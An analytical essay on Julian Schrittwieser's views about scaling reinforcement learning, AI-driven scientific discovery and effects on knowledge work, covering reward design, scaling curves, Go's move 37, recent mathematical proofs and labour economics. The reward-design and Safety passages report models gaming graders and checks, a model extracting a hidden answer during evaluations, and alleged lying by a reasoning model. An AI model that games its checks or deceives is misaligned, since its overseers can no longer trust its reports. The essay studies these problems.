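Verifiable rewards are the most similar to the reward for winning a game of Go, and they are easy to apply millions of times. But many jobs have no such check. In Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI's Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*, Misha Laskin of the start-up Reflection AI identifies this as a central difficulty, along with building reward models that increasingly clever systems can't game.

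Process rewards would ease the shortage of feedback that Karpathy describes, since they give feedback at every step. He doubts that they work well yet. Assigning partial credit automatically is hard, and when the grader is a language model, the model in training can discover nonsense that the grader scores highly. Developers can therefore get richer feedback, or feedback on more kinds of work, but usually only by using a grader that is easier to fool. This may be one reason METR found models weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

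The same problem affects what Schrittwieser calls the data flywheel, in which better models produce better attempts, which then help train the next models. AlphaGo Zero is the purest example, because its games improved with each round and the rules of Go always determined the winner correctly. When the reward is faulty, mistakes also help train the next models.

For companies that only want to use agents, Schrittwieser recommends trying tools and prompts before custom RL. This is sensible, if only because a prompt is easy to change and can often be reused when a better model comes out.

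### What more RL compute buys

Schrittwieser sees no wall in RL, according to Learning Library. A week or so before the interview, Khatri and colleagues had published the first large public study of the question, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They found that a model's pass rate on new problems of the same type follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

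C is the compute spent on RL, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run and closely predicted the second half.

The ceiling is a weaker objection to Schrittwieser's view than it may seem, because it applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, and developers can change both. In the study, a much larger model overtook the standard one with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher ceiling. Better pre-trained models make RL more productive, which supports his view that pre-training and RL belong together.

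The stronger argument for a slowdown is that scaling up RL will eventually require large increases in total compute. Khatri and colleagues note that the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training. From there, a lab could increase RL compute about 27-fold, to the level of pre-training, and its total compute would not quite double. The next ten-fold increase in RL would multiply the total by 5.5. Labs were moving quickly through the early increases, which add relatively little to the total. OpenAI's RL compute rose more than ten-fold between two successive reasoning models, o1 and o3.

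In November 2025, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever thought the period of cheap RL might already be over. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports him saying that companies now spend more on RL than on pre-training and get relatively little learning for it. He based the spending claim on what people say on Twitter, so it is weak evidence about budgets, but his view of the returns deserves more weight.

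The results from 2026 are mixed. METR's November measurements show no slowdown in the best models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) cite Meta's report that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose log-linearly with more RL, meaning that each doubling of RL added about the same number of points. They also fitted a log-linear curve and one that levels off to two RL runs of their own, then extended the runs to nearly twice the compute. The model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear prediction, while the one trained on mathematics and code flattened out. Their models had only 12 to 14 billion parameters, so neither result is strong evidence about a frontier lab's largest runs.

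### Does RL teach anything new?

Cheng and colleagues also examined whether RL gives a model new ways to reason or makes it use its existing ones more often. One test compares how many problems a model solves on a single try with how many it solves at least once in 1,024 tries. In mathematics, RL usually raised the first number and lowered the second, so the model became more reliable but lost some solutions it used to find occasionally. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the original Qwen model rarely succeeded, both numbers rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% on one try and from 34% to 51% over 1,024.

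The researchers compared 16 answers to each question before and after RL and found that the average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66. This resembles what happened to AlphaGo's policy network. However, 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that was absent from the original model's 16 answers to that question. Those strategies may not be new, since the original model might have used them in a larger sample. The researchers prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that RL can increase the number of problems solved just by making rare strategies more common.

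This hardly matters for Schrittwieser's forecasts about work, because an employer has no use for a skill that a model displays once in a thousand attempts, and most of the value comes from making it dependable. It matters more that the benefits of RL carry over unpredictably to other tasks. The same mathematics training had opposite effects on Qwen and Gemma, two families of open models, in many tasks outside mathematics. Labs therefore can't assume that RL on tasks they can check will improve a model's performance on tasks they can't.

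### Safety

Schrittwieser also sees a safety benefit in starting from human text. A system that learns everything from rewards would not necessarily acquire human values, while a model trained on human writing at least starts with some grasp of them. The AI safety researcher Davidad reasons similarly in Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. AlphaGo Zero had made him more pessimistic because it showed that a system could become capable without acquiring human values. He has since become more hopeful, partly because he thinks pre-training on human text makes models slightly good from the start.

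He adds that RL can undo the safety benefit of human text when a model learns to game its checks, and he blames this for what he regards as pathological lying by OpenAI's o3. That is one researcher's diagnosis, but gaming of this kind is well documented. In a recent case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted a hidden answer during METR's tests, although the tests could not establish that RL had caused it. The benefit may therefore shrink as labs put more of their compute into RL, unless their rewards become harder to game.

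Schrittwieser's other safeguards are interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and safety checks before launch. Behavioural checks are least reliable for a model that has learned to pass them. Interpretability could help by revealing that a model is looking for the expected answer instead of solving the problem. But if developers also rewarded models for doing well on interpretability checks, models could learn to game those too.

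## Scientific discovery and the effects on work

Schrittwieser thinks AI systems were already finding new things years ago, and that it is still uncertain how important their discoveries will become. His best-known example is a move in a game of Go.

### Move 37

In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, in Seoul in March 2016, AlphaGo placed its stone for move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Strong players usually made this kind of move, a shoulder hit, closer to the edge, because on the fifth line it lets the opponent take a lot of territory underneath. Commentators thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply, and the stone proved to be very well placed as the game developed. AlphaGo won the game and later the match, four games to one.

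From its training on human games, AlphaGo estimated that a human would play the move about one time in 10,000. Its search chose the move anyway because it rated the resulting positions highly. According to Global Advisors, Schrittwieser still considers this highly relevant to the old doubt that neural networks can do more than mimic. Learning Library reports that he expects a similar moment in science as agents work for longer, though nobody can know beforehand what it will be.

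Strange ideas are easier to test in Go than in science, because a game produces a winner within a few hours. In biology, testing one can take years, and until then it may be hard to tell from a mistake.

### What counts as a discovery

A "novel discovery" can mean a result that nobody had before, one that surprises experts, or one that changes a field. Move 37 surprised experts, and professionals changed how they played after studying AlphaGo's games. Schrittwieser's other two examples, both DeepMind systems from 2022 that he worked on, are more modest.

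For each competitive programming problem, AlphaCode generated a huge number of candidate programs, discarded those that failed the example tests, and submitted up to ten of the rest. In simulated contests it did about as well as the median competitor. AlphaCode wrote its own programs, but the people who set the problems already knew how to solve them, so it showed problem-solving ability without producing results that people didn't already have.

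AlphaTensor did produce new results. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices (grids of numbers) in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Using his method twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaTensor, which adapted AlphaZero to treat the search for a shorter method as a one-player game, reduced this to 47, but only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. It also cut the record for 5×5 matrices in that arithmetic from 98 to 96, and two mathematicians reached 95 within days. DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, where Strassen's 49 had been the record for 56 years.

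These examples show that AI can find something new, but they are weak evidence that it will soon make discoveries on the scale of a Nobel Prize.

### The Nobel forecast

Learning Library's commentator gives the date for something like a Nobel-level scientific breakthrough as "2027, 2028 somewhere in there". This account is second-hand, so the date is approximate and the exact claim is uncertain, especially how much help the AI could have from people.

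Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has made a similar forecast with an earlier date and an easier condition. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026) reports that in May he predicted a Nobel-worthy breakthrough within a year by humans and AI working together. Something close to this has already happened, as the 2024 chemistry prize went partly to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. Clark had earlier made a more ambitious forecast, quoted by the software developer Willison, that AI systems would match or exceed the intellectual capabilities of Nobel laureates by late 2026 or early 2027.

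Waiting for an actual Nobel prize would be a poor way to test any of these forecasts. Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 chemistry prize, told Grove (2026), in *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?*, that AI won't speed up recognition much, because it takes time to show that a discovery is useful and lasting. Stefan Hell, a 2014 chemistry laureate, thinks a scientist also has to recognise why a finding matters and show how it will change science. He compares people who miss this to the Vikings, who reached America without changing the world. By Hell's standard, an AI that produced the right answer among a thousand others and left a person to notice it would have made only part of the discovery.

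### The record in 2026

In mid-2025, AI models matched the best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By December 2026, AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). The post compares the shock to what Go professionals went through after AlphaGo, but notes that Go players can keep competing with each other however strong the machines become, whereas a theorem stays proved once someone has proved it.

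The most famous problem to fall was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved on 20 November with internal Claude models. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable values of s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to nearly all complex numbers and ask where it equals zero. The hypothesis is that every zero, apart from a well-understood family, has a real part of exactly 1/2. This matters because the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis is true, the error in a standard smooth estimate of how many primes lie below x grows no faster than √x × log x. Since √x has about half as many digits as x, roughly the first half of the estimate's digits would be correct.

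OpenAI's models had taken a large step towards this a few weeks earlier. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, picks out a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis from the 722 mathematical papers that OpenAI released on 6 October. Under this weaker hypothesis, the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the line with real part 1, which limits the error to a power of x with an exponent below 1. The full hypothesis lowers the exponent to 1/2, apart from a logarithmic factor.

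The Riemann proof is plainly a new result, though its conclusion was less surprising because most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis and many had published theorems that assumed it. Whether it changes the field will depend on what people learn from the proof, and two weeks is too short to know. The result can't literally fulfil the forecast because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but it is hard to argue that it wasn't difficult enough.

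Some mathematicians think counting solved problems misses the purpose of their subject. Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* starts from the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is understanding, not theorems by themselves. OpenAI's release of 722 papers is a good test of this view. According to Grossman's *Mathslopapocalypse* (2026), the company retracted three of the papers and revised 14 more within a day, a small share of the total. Some papers were hard to read even when their correctness was not in question. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

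The mathematician Terence Tao has a different worry, that researchers are using up good open problems faster than they can replace them (Tao, 2026). Anyone can invent a new question, such as the value of some very distant digit of pi, but very few questions have answers that teach us anything. If he is right, the recent rate of solving problems can't last, and a slowdown would not mean that the models had stopped improving.

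*Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes a comparable case in theoretical physics. Von Hippel challenged AI companies to do a calculation in his former field, and Claude completed it a month later. The task was to compute a nine-loop amplitude, a very precise approximation of how particles scatter, in a simplified theory that physicists use to develop their methods. He chose a problem where the obstacle was the amount of computation, because nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone finds it. The result was new, but it matters mostly for what it shows about AI.

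Yaghi's laboratory example is closer to what Schrittwieser has in mind. Yaghi's team gave ChatGPT a page and a half about their crystal chemistry and the checks they needed. Most of its suggestions were obvious, but a few would never have occurred to them. Within three rounds of experiments, they had made a material more crystalline than any previously reported. Yaghi compares the two weeks this took with ten years of earlier work. This is one laureate's account of his own lab, but it resembles Move 37 in the main respects, because experts had missed the idea and it passed a test.

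### When checking is slow

The main objection to extrapolating from mathematics is that a computer can check a formal proof quickly, while researchers in other sciences may have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, accepts much of this. In Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, he says that AI has the most impact where evaluation is objective, rapid and scalable, and gives mathematics, chip design and computational biology as examples. Developers can also most easily give a model verifiable rewards in these fields.

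Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) describes an example of the imbalance. A Claude model designed small proteins to attach to the toxins, working from one prompt and four follow-ups. Two companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then had to test 211 designs in the laboratory.

Hell expects the same limit in medicine. He told Grove that AI produces all sorts of answers but won't find a cure for cancer, because someone has to understand when it is right and confirm the finding in the laboratory.

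A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If a share a of a project's time goes on work that AI makes k times faster, the whole project speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

If thinking, coding and writing take 40% of a project's time and experiments take the rest, making those three ten times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of about 1.6. Making them instantaneous raises that to only about 1.7.

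The calculation assumes a fixed number of experiments, and Yaghi's case is important because that number can fall. If a model suggests better experiments, a lab can reach its goal in three rounds instead of dozens, even though each round takes as long as before. Michael Levitt, another chemistry laureate, also expects robots to do all experiments within ten years. But better suggestions help less when a single test takes a long time, as in a clinical trial, or when nobody was looking for the discovery. Walter Gilbert, who won the 1980 chemistry prize, told Grove that big discoveries come from results outside the hypothesis, and he worries that researchers guided by the same models will converge on the same questions.

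Schrittwieser's date therefore looks quite plausible for a discovery in theory or computation, or for one that a lab can confirm in weeks. It looks much too early for a new treatment that has to be proven in long trials, unless the work is already well advanced.

### Ten times more productive

Schrittwieser also expects AI to make knowledge workers far more productive. Learning Library attributes to him a prediction of a ten-fold gain by about April 2027, 18 months after the interview. The nearest thing to support for this comes from his employer, Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* says that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But more code doesn't necessarily mean proportionately more progress. METR estimated that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, far less than the eight-fold increase in code.

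Schrittwieser doesn't expect AI to replace people one for one. His reason is comparative advantage, which economists use to explain why a country gains from trade even with one that makes everything more efficiently. Suppose that in an hour a person can write two reports or hold four client meetings, and an AI system can write 40 reports or hold eight meetings. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five reports for each meeting it holds, while the person gives up only half a report. If the person spends an hour on meetings instead of reports, the AI can hold four fewer meetings and write 20 more reports. Together they hold the same number of meetings and write 18 more reports.

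This shows that there is still useful work for the person to do, but it doesn't show what the work will pay. An employer who can get the same thing from an AI won't pay a person more than the AI would cost:

highest wage = price of an AI hour × (person's hourly output ÷ AI's hourly output)

| Price of an AI hour | Highest hourly wage for reports | Highest hourly wage for meetings |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $5 | $50 |
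| $10 | $0.50 | $5 |
| $1 | $0.05 | $0.50 |

The person has a comparative advantage in meetings in every row, which supports a decent wage when the AI costs $100 an hour but not when it costs $10. Comparative advantage protects wages only while AI is scarce enough to be expensive, or while people can do something that AI can't. Cheap AI would also lower the price of reports and meetings, but that would do little to help someone whose rent stays the same.

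Doing work that AI can't do may not protect workers' pay. Autor (2026), in *LAIbor Economics*, notes that tasks which resist automation create demand for labour, but asks whether such bottlenecks amount to rising scarcity. If everyone who used to write reports starts competing to hold meetings, pay for meetings can fall even though no AI can do them. The effects will also vary by occupation. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers expected AI to give radiologists and therapists more time for patients, while travel agents and data entry workers might find their jobs simplified with nothing better to move on to.

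Schrittwieser regards who benefits as a political question, and the example supports him. Total output is higher in every row of the table, but how much of it goes to the person varies. Governments could tax and share the gains, or spread ownership of the AI more widely, but the economics doesn't force them to.

### What the labour market shows so far

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, has argued in an essay that AI has not materially increased unemployment and that it mainly augments labour, according to StationLM's *The AI Daily Brief*. Anthropic's research from January also suggests that AI makes highly skilled professionals more productive without replacing them, according to Fortune. The essay and the research support Schrittwieser's view, but both come from his employer, which sells the technology.

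The unemployment rate could also understate the early effects. If companies stop hiring beginners, some of those beginners will take worse jobs or stay in education, so they won't count as unemployed.

If AI first replaced the help that experienced people used to need, there would probably be fewer openings for beginners. Levitt told Grove that heads of scientific labs will need fewer doctoral students and postdocs, and that this could prevent the next generation of senior scientists from developing. According to the post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, mathematicians already fear for their jobs, and senior researchers are leaving for AI labs.

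A ten-fold gain across knowledge work would show clearly in national productivity figures. If knowledge work took up a third of all working hours and became ten times more productive, the economy could produce the same output in 70% of the time, raising output per hour by 43%. But new capabilities spread through the economy more slowly than models improve, as Clark and McCrory discuss in *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, an interview published by The Transcript Desk. Models could therefore become capable of a ten-fold gain well before the economy achieves one, and April 2027 looks much too early for the economy to do so.
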